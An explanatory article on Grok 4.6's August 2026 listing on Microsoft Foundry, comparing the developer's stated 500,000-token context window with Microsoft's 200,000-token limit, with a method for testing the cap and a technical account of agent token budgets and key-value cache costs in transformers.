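# Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry and its 500,000-token context window

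## The August 2026 listing and the terms needed to follow it

Grok 4.6 is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns of language from a very large body of text and produces new text piece by piece. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded as xAI, developed the model and released it on 12 August 2026. On 26 August, Microsoft added it to Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform where organisations choose, test, run and govern AI models. Microsoft listed it as a public preview, which means customers could use it before Microsoft declared it ready for general use, normally with weaker promises about the service.

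SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 has a context window of 500,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and produces, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting both the input and what the model has written so far, so its size matters for long documents and long jobs.

### The model and its maker

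The company changed its name so recently that sources disagree on what to call it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026; Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of the combined value at $250 billion. The name SpaceXAI dates from a 6 July post on X, which Gizmodo (2026) reported. Microsoft still lists the provider as xAI. The spelling "SpaceXSI" appears in SpaceXAI's *Reasoning*, a developer documentation page last updated on 23 November, and in Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026), a German news item from December. It is unclear whether that spelling is a slip or a further renaming, but all these names refer to the same company.

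Grok 4.6 came out just five weeks after Grok 4.5, which was released on 8 July. SpaceXAI pitched Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reading the result, and then making the next call until the task is finished. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes the new model as a continuation of Grok 4.5 with a particular focus on "long-running agents" and on visual and interactive projects. The focus on agents is one reason the context window matters. Tool results take up room in it, so an agent working through a large codebase can need a lot of space even if its user typed a single line.

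SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 had a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5, using engineering data and curated material about reasoning and technical concepts that other models had generated. The next step was supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train a model on sample prompts paired with ready-made answers. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes this step as mainly a way to get answers into a user-friendly format. SpaceXAI seems to have wanted more than that, since it had Grok 4.5 regenerate the samples across science, software engineering and knowledge work, then used model-based checks to filter out bad ones. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks included web development, computer-aided design and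 tuning low-level code for speed.

The model accepts text and images and produces only text. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6* (2026), the documentation page for developers, puts the end of the model's knowledge at 1 February 2026. The company reported that the model's composite score on nine benchmarks was level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI's release post does not give the model's size, but Microsoft refers to a "1.5T-scale model family", which presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Because the phrase describes a family, it is a loose guide to the size of Grok 4.6 itself.

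Grok 4.6 was SpaceXAI's newest model for 40 days. On 21 September the company released Grok 4.7, which uses a larger base model, at the same price (*Introducing Grok 4.7*, 2026). In early December Schock reported rumours of a Grok 4.8, with no official date.

### Foundry and its model catalog

Foundry, called Azure AI Foundry until recently, is part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. According to SpaceXAI's developer guide, a customer first creates a resource, which holds the security, billing and networking settings, and a project, where colleagues work together. The customer then deploys the model inside the project, which means setting up an instance of it that can answer requests. The customer names this deployment, and programs must use that name to call the model. Code that requests "grok-4.6" from SpaceXAI's own service may therefore need a small change to work on Foundry.

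Customers find models through the model catalog, a list with a page for each model. In a roundup of the summer's changes to Foundry, Microsoft (2026) noted that people can now browse and compare models in the catalog without signing in. The roundup lists twelve models that joined the catalog in July and August, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The last entry is grok-4.6, dated 26 August, with the status "Preview".

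Microsoft's catalog page for *grok-4.6* describes the model, the tasks Microsoft considers it suited to, and the uses Microsoft rules out, such as medical, legal or financial decisions without human oversight. It then lists the provider, the types of input and output, the release stage, the size of the context window and the maximum length of an answer.

The page also carries the label "Direct from Azure", which Microsoft gives to models that it sells, hosts and supports itself. A customer who deploys Grok 4.6 this way deals with Microsoft alone and sends requests to Microsoft's infrastructure. The customer is therefore subject to Microsoft's limits, which may differ from those on SpaceXAI's own service. The stated window is the context window that a model's developer publishes, and the served window is the one that a particular cloud or provider accepts for the same model. A provider can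 serve less than the developer states, for instance to save memory on its machines.

Neither figure guarantees good work, because a model may accept a long input and still miss a detail in the middle of it. A model's effective context is the longest input with which it still performs a given task well. It varies by task, and researchers have to measure it.

### Two announcements on one day

In a short announcement on 26 August, *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.6 its latest flagship and says the model offers a "500k context window" and four settings for reasoning effort: low, medium, high and xhigh. The company recommends the model for coding agents, engineering copilots, research assistants and office automation. The announcement gives no price and does not mention that the release is a preview. It refers readers to Microsoft's announcement and SpaceXAI's own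 integration guide for deployment details.

The reasoning effort setting controls how much intermediate text a model such as Grok 4.6 generates to work through a problem before it answers. SpaceXAI's reasoning documentation recommends "low" for simple tool calls where speed matters, "medium" for complex data analysis and reasoning over long contexts, and "high" for very hard problems. The "xhigh" setting, introduced with Grok 4.6, is for cases where the quality of the answer matters more than the wait. The default is "high", and no setting turns reasoning off. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens as well as the other tokens they use.

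Microsoft's announcement of the same day, reproduced in Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, is longer and has a different emphasis. It does say that the release is a public preview, and it lists prices per million tokens of $2.00 for input, $6.00 for output and $0.50 for input that the system can reuse from an earlier request. Most of the text is about work that takes many steps. Microsoft writes that agents have to plan, recover from errors, navigate tools and keep making progress with little supervision. It cites three benchmarks, which cover work in a computer terminal, building 3D models through code and long office projects, and notes that the results come from the model's provider.

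Microsoft does not give a context length or mention the four reasoning settings in this text, although SpaceXAI put both features at the top of its own post.

The lack of a stated context length in Microsoft's announcement is a reason to check the 500,000-token figure, though it doesn't prove the figure wrong. Announcements leave out many specifications, and most entries in Microsoft's roundup of the summer's models give no context length either. But the roundup does mention a one-million-token window for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and an expansion to 400,000 tokens for one of OpenAI's chat models. Microsoft advertises long windows as a selling point, and a 500,000-token window for Grok would have fitted well in an announcement about long-running work.

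*Grok 4.6 Илона Маска добрался до Microsoft Foundry* (Jin, 2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT two days after the launch, names the 500,000-token window as one of the model's main features. It credits only SpaceXAI's website, so it adds no independent evidence about what Foundry accepts. SpaceXAI's documentation does not settle the matter either. The page that gives the 500,000-token figure was last updated on 12 August, two weeks before the launch on Foundry, and does not list Foundry among the places where the model runs.

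### How much text 500,000 tokens is

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The tokenizer uses a fixed list, which engineers build from the character sequences that occur most often in a large sample of writing. A common English word is usually on the list and counts as one token. A rarer word splits into two or more tokens, and punctuation marks often count as separate tokens, so a token is a little less than a word on average.

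For readers who want the window in familiar units, Jin equates 500,000 tokens with 350,000 to 400,000 words, or hundreds of pages. The figures imply a rate of 0.7 to 0.8 of a word per token:

- 500,000 tokens × 0.7 = 350,000 words, and 500,000 × 0.8 = 400,000 words
- 200,000 tokens × 0.7 = 140,000 words, and 200,000 × 0.8 = 160,000 words

At 500 words a page, the larger window holds 700 to 800 pages and the smaller one 280 to 320. Documents can never fill the whole window, because the instructions to the model, its reasoning and its answer must also fit.

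Jin's headline describes the model as able to keep all this text "in memory". That metaphor fits a single task, but text from an earlier conversation does not affect the answer unless the application puts it into the window again.

The rate of 0.7 to 0.8 words per token suits ordinary English prose. Program code usually has fewer words per token because much of it is brackets, dots, operators and invented names. SpaceXAI's documentation for Grok 4.6 includes a one-line function meant to find the median of a list. A word processor, which counts words by the spaces between them, would count three in that line, but the line contains 22 names, numbers and punctuation marks. Tokenizers merge some common runs of punctuation, but the line would probably still take up a dozen tokens or more.

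Tables also use many tokens, for a similar reason. Many tokenizers split numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 1,234,567 takes five tokens, three for the digits and two for the commas. Each cell also needs a separator. A spreadsheet that looks small on screen can therefore fill more of the window than several pages of prose.

In other languages, the number of words per token depends heavily on the sample from which the engineers compiled the list. These samples tend to contain far more English than anything else, so fewer words from other languages get their own entries, and the tokenizer builds the rest from fragments. Grammar adds to the effect in Russian, where nouns change their endings with case and number, and each form is less frequent than the single English word that translates it. Half a million tokens of Russian would therefore probably hold fewer than the 350,000 words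 that Jin's Russian readers might expect. Words per token is a less meaningful measure for Chinese, which puts no spaces between words.

Tokenizers also differ between companies, so one model's rate is only a rough guide to another's. A developer who needs to know whether a set of contracts or a code repository will fit should send a sample to Grok, check the token count returned with the answer, and then compare the result with the right limit. The two companies give different figures for that limit.

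SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 has a context window of 500,000 tokens and repeated that figure when it announced the model on Foundry. Microsoft listed 200,000 tokens on its catalog page for the model as of 29 August 2026.

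## Whether Foundry accepts 500,000 tokens or 200,000

Customers who use Grok 4.6 on Foundry should plan for 200,000 tokens. Microsoft publishes that figure and runs the servers that accept or reject each request. The listing doesn't prove that Foundry rejects longer prompts, because Microsoft's catalog has contradicted itself about Grok models before, but most of the other evidence suggests the limit is real.

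Even SpaceXAI's own links lead to the lower figure. Its announcement links to xAI's *Microsoft Foundry*, an integration guide that tells developers to check the model card (the model's page in the Foundry catalog) for the current context window. The guide also warns that features on Foundry may differ slightly from those on xAI's own service. Microsoft's card for Grok 4.6 gives the limit as "200k" in a table of quick facts and "up to 200,000 tokens" in a list of capabilities.

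### The published limits

Amazon offers Grok 4.6 on Bedrock, its counterpart to Foundry, and Google offers it on Google Cloud. Amazon's *Grok 4.6* and Google's *Grok 4.6* both list a context window of about half a million tokens.

| Where the model runs | Context window (tokens) | Longest answer (tokens) | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's own service | 500,000 | not listed | 12 August 2026 |
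| Microsoft Foundry | 200,000 | 128,000 | 29 August 2026, same on 5 October |
| Amazon Bedrock | 500,000 | not listed | 8 September 2026 |
| Google Cloud | 524,288 | not listed | 11 October 2026 |

Google's figure, 524,288, is a power of two (512 × 1,024), and engineers often size memory in powers of two. It may be the same model's technical limit, which SpaceXAI may simply round down to 500,000.

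Weeks after the launch, on 5 October, Microsoft's *xAI* catalog page, which lists all eight Grok models on Foundry, still showed 200k and 128k for Grok 4.6. Microsoft's documentation site, Learn, also has a table of the models Microsoft sells directly, but the May 2026 version predates Grok 4.6 and doesn't list it.

ModelCompare's *Grok 4.6*, a third-party comparison, covered 36 offerings of the model by 13 November. It gives 200K for the two Azure entries, 524K for Google's and 500K for the other 33. Those 33 are much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many belong to gateways, which pass a customer's request on to another company's servers and may just repeat SpaceXAI's figure. One gateway's entry for Grok 4.6 on Google's cloud shows 500K, although Google lists 524,288. Similarly, Optimizely's *Azure AI Foundry Provider* gives Grok 4.1 Fast a window of 2 million tokens on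 Azure, where Microsoft lists 128,000. ModelCompare's Azure entries are more interesting because they differ from the usual 500K, but they probably come from Microsoft's catalog and so don't confirm it independently.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft counts the answer as well as the prompt towards the 200,000 tokens. On most services the two share one window, and Vercel, which runs one of the gateways, specifies this for its 500K version of Grok 4.6. Microsoft does the same for OpenAI's newer models, and its Learn table splits GPT-5.5's 1,050,000 tokens into 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. If Foundry's Grok 4.6 follows the same rule, a program that reserves the full 128,000 tokens for the answer has 72,000 left for the prompt.

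For some older OpenAI models, such as o3, Microsoft lists separate limits of 200,000 tokens for input and 100,000 for output. If Grok 4.6's limits are also separate, it could handle 328,000 tokens in total. The label "context window" more naturally suggests that input and output share one limit, but either way the total on Foundry is well below 500,000.

### Earlier Grok models on Azure

Microsoft has repeatedly listed smaller context windows for Grok models than xAI has, most clearly for Grok 4.3. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.3* lists a window of one million tokens on Oracle's cloud, including both prompt and response, while Microsoft's *grok-4.3* lists 200,000. The smaller number seems deliberate, since Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows* says Microsoft promoted the 200,000-token window as a way to process large documents and keep long conversations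 going.

The gap was even wider for Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker model from September 2025. xAI advertised a window of 2 million tokens. *Announcing the Grok 4 Fast Models from xAI*, a post on Microsoft's blog, gives the window on Azure as "approximately 131K" (Moneypenny, 2025), less than 7 percent of xAI's figure.

Grok 4 is messier. xAI gave its window as 256,000 tokens, and Microsoft has published at least three different figures:

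- 128K in Microsoft's blog post introducing the model, and 128k again in the catalog list of October 2026
- 256,000 in Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the model's catalog page, which Microsoft last updated in September 2025
- 262,000 in the Learn table of May 2026

The 256,000 and 262,000 figures are probably the same limit, because "K" can mean 1,000 or 1,024, and 256 × 1,024 is 262,144. The 131K for Grok 4 Fast is likely 128 × 1,024 for the same reason. The two meanings of "K" can't explain the difference between 128K and 256K, so either at least one of Microsoft's pages was wrong or the company changed the limit without updating all of them.

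The blog post is also a poor guide to the limit because one of its examples would not fit in 128,000 tokens. Microsoft suggests that Grok 4 could read all of Shakespeare's plays and answer a question connecting several of them. The plays run to roughly 800,000 words, but 128,000 tokens hold only about 90,000 to 102,000 words at the usual 0.7 to 0.8 words per token.

Microsoft often serves Grok with a much smaller context window than xAI advertises, so a limit of 200,000 tokens is plausible for Grok 4.6. But Microsoft's published limits for Grok are unreliable enough that a single catalog entry shouldn't settle the question.

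### Why the figures might differ

Neither company's announcement explains the gap, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft caps the model at 200,000 tokens. A shorter window uses less memory, so the same machines can serve more customers at once.

Microsoft has documented similar caps on other models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has a window of 1,047,576 tokens, but Microsoft limits it to 300,000 on standard and provisioned managed deployments and to 128,000 on batch deployments, which process large jobs in the background. The Learn table lists the full window and these limits in the same cell.

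In another case, JP (2025) wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Azure had rejected a long prompt to a Llama 3.2 model from Meta. JP understood from Meta that the model's context window was 128K tokens, but Azure's error message gave the maximum as 8,192.

Foundry has no platform-wide limit near 200,000 tokens, since Microsoft serves GPT-5.5 there with more than a million. If Grok 4.6 is capped, the cap comes from how Microsoft has set up that model. Cloud providers do change such settings. For example, Amazon sets the default reasoning effort for Grok 4.6 to low, whereas SpaceXAI's default is high.

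Microsoft may also have set the limit only for the preview and intend to raise it later. Microsoft's *Grok 3* gave that model's context length as "up to 16k tokens (131K coming soon)", but Microsoft makes no such promise for Grok 4.6. The other Grok models also give little reason to expect a larger window when the preview ends. Grok 4.1 Fast had a 128,000-token window in preview in May and still had it in October, by which time the model was generally available. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, also kept its 256,000-token window when it left preview. The limit would still apply during the preview, so this explanation matters mainly to customers deciding whether to wait.

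The last possibility is that the figure is a mistake and that someone filled in the page for Grok 4.6 from the page for Grok 4.3. Microsoft's catalog gives good grounds for suspecting this, because another of its pages evidently contains text pasted in from material on other models. *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, the page for a model from earlier in 2026, contains three context lengths: 256,000 under "Long context", 262000 in the specifications, and 2M in a caution about tasks "beyond 2M tokens". It also includes a safety warning about Grok 4.1 and advises customers to switch to the reasoning version for deeper analysis, although the page is already for that version.

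The page for Grok 4.6 shows fewer signs of copying. It lists an output limit of 128k, while the page for Grok 4.3 lists 8,192, so someone did revise the technical limits. The phrase "up to 200,000 tokens" is also new, as the description of Grok 4.3 mentions only "a large context window". An editor could still have repeated an outdated number in the new description.

SpaceXAI could also have caused some confusion. It charges more for long prompts, which it describes in the web version of its documentation as requests that "exceed the 200K context window". A hurried reader could take 200K for the size of the window, even though 500,000 appears earlier on the same page. There is no evidence that anyone at Microsoft made this error, and Microsoft was already listing 200k for Grok 4.3.

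Microsoft's pricing is also weak evidence for a 200,000-token cap. SpaceXAI doubles its rates once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, while Microsoft announced a single price for Grok 4.6, as the copy from Argon Systems shows. Microsoft would not need a second price if Foundry accepted no prompts that long. However, Amazon's page for the model has no higher rate for long prompts either, and Amazon lists the full 500K window.

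The 200,000-token limit is more likely a real cap than a mistake, mostly because Microsoft knowingly sold Grok 4.3 with the same limit and the new page's other limits look freshly written. A customer with a 300,000-token job should not assume the catalog is wrong.

### When a quota stops a request first

Cloud providers also set quotas on how much a customer can send in a given time, so a customer may reach the quota before filling a large context window.

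Google Cloud lists a context window of 524,288 tokens, but its quota per minute is 188,000 input tokens, 16,000 output tokens and 13 requests. A prompt that filled the window would use almost three minutes of the input quota. If Google refuses any request larger than one minute's quota, the longest prompt a customer can send is 188,000 tokens, which is shorter than Foundry's limit of 200,000. Google doesn't state on its page how it treats such requests.

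The quota matters for shorter prompts too. A program that sends all 13 requests allowed per minute can average about 14,500 input tokens per request. An agent that reads a large codebase resends its growing history with every step, so it could reach the quota within a few steps while most of the window is still empty.

SpaceXAI's own service allows far more, at 50 million tokens a minute, enough to fill the 500,000-token window 100 times. Quotas also vary between accounts and can change. Amazon, for instance, may adjust a customer's default quota based on region and payment history, or after the customer requests an increase.

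On Foundry, Microsoft manages quotas for each customer's Azure resource, according to xAI's guide. A low quota can look like a small context window. *Microsoft Foundry*, a troubleshooting page from Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools, covers a 429 error with the text "Max Tokens Exceeded". Semgrep advises raising the deployment's tokens-per-minute limit and, if that fails, asking Microsoft for a larger quota, although the error's wording suggests that the prompt is too long for the model.

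### How a customer could test the limit

Anyone with a Foundry deployment of Grok 4.6 could test its context limit in less than an hour by sending prompts of known length, some below 200,000 tokens and some above.

1. Raise the deployment's quota above 500,000 tokens a minute, if Microsoft allows it, and leave a pause of a minute or more between requests. Otherwise a refusal may come from the quota.
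2. Choose a page of ordinary English as filler. Send one copy, note the number of input tokens that comes back with the answer, then send eleven copies. The difference divided by ten is the length of one copy in tokens. Any fixed text that the service adds to each request drops out of the calculation.
3. Build four prompts of about 150,000, 190,000, 210,000 and 450,000 tokens. Put one code word at the start and another at the end, and ask the model to return both.
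4. Set the reasoning effort to low and limit the answer to about 2,000 tokens.

The limit on the answer matters because a service may count the tokens reserved for the answer toward the context window. In the error that JP received, Azure added 2,048 tokens for the answer to the 111,089 in the messages and compared the total with the maximum. If Foundry limits Grok to 200,000 tokens, it could therefore reject a request with a 190,000-token prompt and 20,000 tokens reserved for the answer, even though the prompt alone would fit.

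If Foundry accepts the prompt of 190,000 tokens and refuses the one of 210,000, the cap is real. The error message should confirm this. Microsoft's documentation includes an example of a GPT-4.1 request that is too long, which returns a 400 error with the code "context_length_exceeded" and a message giving both the maximum and the length of the request. That example uses Chat Completions, one of the two interfaces for calling Grok 4.6 on Foundry. Through the other, Responses, the same problem with GPT-4.1 produced only a general server error, so Chat Completions is better for the test.

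If Foundry answers all four prompts, the customer should compare the input token counts with the prompt lengths. If they match, the catalog figure is too low. If the count for the longest prompt stops near 200,000, the service has probably cut off part of the text, and the model may fail to return one of the code words. A missing code word alone does not prove that the service cut off text, because a model can overlook something in its window.

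One more request would show whether the prompt and the answer share the 200,000 tokens. The customer could resend the 150,000-token prompt with the answer limit set to 100,000. That totals 250,000, so a refusal would point to a shared window. At Microsoft's announced price, input would cost about $2 for the four main prompts and another 30 cents for this one.

The result would apply only to the deployment type tested, at the time of the test. Microsoft's limits for GPT-4.1 differ between standard and batch deployments, and the company can change a preview model's settings. A customer who depends on the answer should therefore rerun the test after moving to another deployment type or when the preview ends.

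## What fills a context window and what it takes to compute

An agent resends its whole history with every request, adding the latest tool result at the end, because the model keeps no record between calls. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, token use therefore grows both with the number of calls and with the amount of text in each one. The context limit applies to each request separately, and a request from a coding agent usually has to make room for all of these:

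- System instructions, which set out how the model should behave and format its answers. They take 4,200 tokens in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the coding agent Claude Code. Notes about the user, the project and the computer add about 3,100, and one-line descriptions of skills, which are sets of instructions the agent can load when it needs them, add 450.
- Tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what inputs it needs. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five services, including GitHub and Slack.
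- Documents and source files. The source files in the simulated session take 1,100 to 2,400 tokens each.
- Earlier turns, meaning the user's previous requests and the model's replies.
- Tool results, such as search hits, test output and error messages.
- The model's reasoning.
- The answer itself.

Reasoning can take up a lot of space in the context window. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) traced Claude Code running on two open models, Gemma and Qwen. With thinking switched on, reasoning made up 29 to 68 percent of the text the models wrote, and the agent kept that reasoning in the window until it had finished the user's current request.

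### A token budget for a coding agent

Suppose an agent has the instructions, notes and skill descriptions above, loads all 58 tool definitions at the start, and keeps 15 percent of the window free. The 15 percent is based on the default setting in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, which summarises its history when the window is 85 percent full, according to a copy of its user guide on Tech Dev Notes.

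| Item | 200,000-token window | 500,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Notes and skill descriptions | 3,530 | 3,530 |
| Definitions of 58 tools | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Free space for the next answer and for summarising | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| Left for the work | 107,270 | 362,270 |

The larger window is 2.5 times the size of the smaller one but leaves 3.4 times as much room for work, because the instructions and tool definitions take the same space in both.

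In Anthropic's simulation, the agent fixes a login bug by reading four files, running a search, editing two files and running the tests. This adds about 11,800 tokens, including the user's request and the replies but not reasoning. If half of what the model writes is reasoning, the fix takes about 14,000 tokens, so the smaller window has room for seven such fixes and the larger one for 25. These figures are rough for Grok because its tokenizer will split the same text differently.

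A 100,000-word manual would take 125,000 to 143,000 tokens, so it would fit only in the larger window. The developer could make room in the smaller one by loading tool definitions only when the agent needs them, which typically saves more than 85 percent of their tokens, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. That would leave about 154,000 tokens for the work, enough for the manual and perhaps one bug fix.

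The size of the tool definitions is the least certain estimate in the budget. Anthropic elsewhere gives a range of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools, but *Understanding Claude Code's /context command* (2026) describes a user whose tool definitions took up 82,000 tokens, 41 percent of the context window.

If a program reserves Foundry's maximum answer length and that space counts towards the smaller window's 200,000 tokens, this budget leaves only 9,270 tokens for the work, less than one bug fix uses.

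Measured runs suggest that 200,000 tokens are enough for most single programming tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Yuan and colleagues found average contexts of 69,000 to 80,000 tokens, with maximums of 146,000 to 166,000. The longest runs may have needed more than these maximums if Claude Code had already begun to summarise them.

Some of the text in a long context is waste. Failed runs often carried more of it than successful ones, because every failed command adds an error message. On a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, Qwen with thinking switched on averaged 79,200 tokens when it failed and 44,400 when it succeeded. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems and found that the more expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A larger window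 would let such an agent run longer but would not stop it from repeating itself.

An agent also sends far more text over a whole task than the window holds at any one time. If the 14,000-token bug fix takes 20 calls and each call adds 700 tokens, the agent sends about 1.39 million input tokens in total, although the window never holds more than about 77,000. The model has already processed almost all of that text, so a server that reprocessed it at every call would waste most of its computation.

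### How a transformer reads a prompt and writes an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and Grok 4.6 presumably is too. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

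Attention works in four steps:

1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. For each token, the layer compares the query with the key of every earlier token and with the token's own key. Each comparison gives a score, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the square root of their length.
3. The layer turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
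4. The layer adds up the values of all those tokens, each multiplied by its weight, to get the output for the token.

In the sentence "The contract that Ann signed has expired", a layer might give "contract" a high weight when it processes "expired". Layers compute these weights several times in parallel, in separate units called heads, and each head can pick up a different kind of connection.

When a request arrives, the server first runs the whole prompt through the model, a phase called prefill. The model can process many tokens in parallel because the full text is already available. Prefill computes the keys and values of every prompt token, which the server stores in the key-value cache, and produces the first token of the answer.

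The server then generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. At each step, it feeds only the newest token into the model, compares that token's query with all the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. A 2,000-token answer takes one prefill and 1,999 decode steps. Without the cache, the server would have to process the entire growing text again for every token, as imec's *What is your GPU* points out.

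Adding text at the end doesn't change the stored keys and values, because each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server can therefore keep an agent's cache between calls and process only the new text. *All About Transformer Inference* covers this process with diagrams.

### Why reading takes 6.25 times the attention work

In a prompt of n tokens, attention compares the first token with one key, the second with two, and the last with n. The total is n × (n + 1) / 2 comparisons for each head in each layer. That is about 20 billion for 200,000 tokens and about 125 billion for 500,000 tokens, so a prompt 2.5 times as long requires about 6.25 times as many comparisons.

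The rest of the work, including the feed-forward parts, grows only in proportion to length. *30 Interview Questions on LLM Inference* counts the operations for one layer, and some terms in that count contain the length while others contain its square. The total computation for a 500,000-token prompt is therefore between 2.5 and 6.25 times the total for a 200,000-token prompt.

SpaceXAI has not published enough about Grok's design to calculate where in that range it falls, but Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B can serve as an example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 94 layers with 64 query heads each, and 22 billion parameters that the model uses for any one token. Each head works with vectors of 128 numbers. Counting two operations per parameter used, and four per number in each attention comparison, gives these approximate totals:

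| Work to read the prompt (quadrillion operations) | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention comparisons | 62 | 385 | 6.25 times |
| Everything else | 9 | 22 | 2.5 times |
| Total | 70 | 407 | 5.8 times |

For this model, attention overtakes everything else at about 29,000 tokens. At the lengths in question here, the square dominates.

An agent whose context grows to 500,000 tokens makes the same 125 billion comparisons per head and layer, but spreads them over many calls. In the runs that Yuan and colleagues traced, 85 to 99.5 percent of the input tokens were already in the cache, and generating text took 91 to 98.6 percent of the models' running time. So processing the input is mostly a problem when a user submits a huge document at once or a server has lost the cache.

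### How much memory the cache takes

The size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The first 2 counts keys and values, which the cache stores separately. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* warns that people often drop a factor of 2, since the common 16-bit format adds a second 2 for the bytes in each number.

Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and 4 key-value heads. vLLM's *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507*, a guide to running the model, confirms the head dimension of 128. With 2 bytes per number, the calculation is:

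- per token: 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes
- for 200,000 tokens: 38.5 GB
- for 500,000 tokens: 96.3 GB

The server holds one copy of the model's parameters for all its users, but each conversation needs its own cache. The server can share cached text between users only where their prompts begin identically. vLLM describes a setup with heavily compressed parameters and 1 byte per number in the cache, where one 288 GB processor has room for about 1.4 million cached tokens. That is enough for seven conversations of 200,000 tokens or two of 500,000, so a provider could use fewer processors by serving a shorter window.

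Memory also limits speed. To generate each token, the processor has to read the conversation's entire cache as well as the parameters. At 4 terabytes a second, reading 38.5 GB would take about 10 milliseconds, and reading 96.3 GB about 24.

Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when memory runs out by running a growing number of agents on a server with two processors. With 15 agents working at once on terminal tasks, the server found 99 percent of the input in its cache and generated about 30 tokens a second for each request. With 25 agents, it kept discarding cached data it soon needed again. The share of input found in the cache fell to 19 percent, and the speed fell to about 10 tokens a second for each request.

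Parameter count is a poor guide to cache size, so the Qwen figures cannot be scaled up to estimate Grok's cache. MinIO calculates a cache of 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3.1-70B. That is 1.7 times as much as Qwen3-235B needs, although Llama has less than a third of the parameters. The difference comes mainly from Llama's 8 key-value heads.

### Ways of cutting the cost

Qwen3-235B already shrinks its cache with a standard method. Its 64 query heads share 4 sets of keys and values, so each set serves 16 heads. With a separate set for every head, the cache for 200,000 tokens would take 616 GB. Sharing makes heads in the same group search the same keys, which limits how much they can specialise. It doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, because each of the 64 heads still computes its own scores.

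Engineers can also shrink the cache by storing each number less precisely. Using 1 byte per number instead of 2 halves its size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that stores most of its cache at about half a byte per number. DeepSeek found only a marginal loss of quality after training the model to tolerate the rounding. It kept 1 byte per number for the most recent tokens, where rounding did more damage.

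A more radical approach is to store fewer entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduced a design in which some layers merge the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, and others merge much longer stretches. The model also keeps the latest tokens unmerged, since they usually matter most for the next word. At one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10 percent of the cache and 27 percent of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Merging loses detail, so an exact figure or name from far back in the text may be harder to recover.

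Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons instead. In DeepSeek's version, a small indexer that needs little compute scores the stored entries, and the full attention step uses only the highest-scoring ones, 512 per token in V4.1-Flash. If the indexer leaves out a relevant clause, the attention step in that layer cannot use it, even though it is in the cache.

The indexer still has to scan the whole text, but DeepSeek has reduced that work too. In the upper half of V4.1-Flash's layers, the first indexer scans everything and selects a shortlist of, for example, 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only that shortlist. Increasing the context from 4,000 to one million tokens raises the computation for each generated token by only a quarter.

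V4.1-Flash also shares caches between layers. Together with the other savings, this reduces the part of the cache that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token, or 445 MB for 500,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B needs 216 times as much. Layers that share a cache no longer have separate representations of distant text, although some still select from it separately. To reduce computation while reading the prompt, the model runs most of it through only 20 of its 40 layers, so the upper layers use half-processed representations of distant text. DeepSeek reports better overall results than with the previous Flash model, but the new model is also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the savings on quality.

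Sparse attention can also speed up older designs. In its instructions for running a smaller Qwen3 model at up to one million tokens, reproduced on FriendliAI's *Qwen3 30B A3B Instruct 2507*, Qwen promises up to three times the speed of standard attention at that length.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size block of numbers that the layer updates with each token, so the work per token stays the same however long the text gets. But old and new text share that fixed space, so the layer gradually loses exact details. Developers therefore tend to combine linear attention with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers, so only a quarter of its layers have a growing cache.

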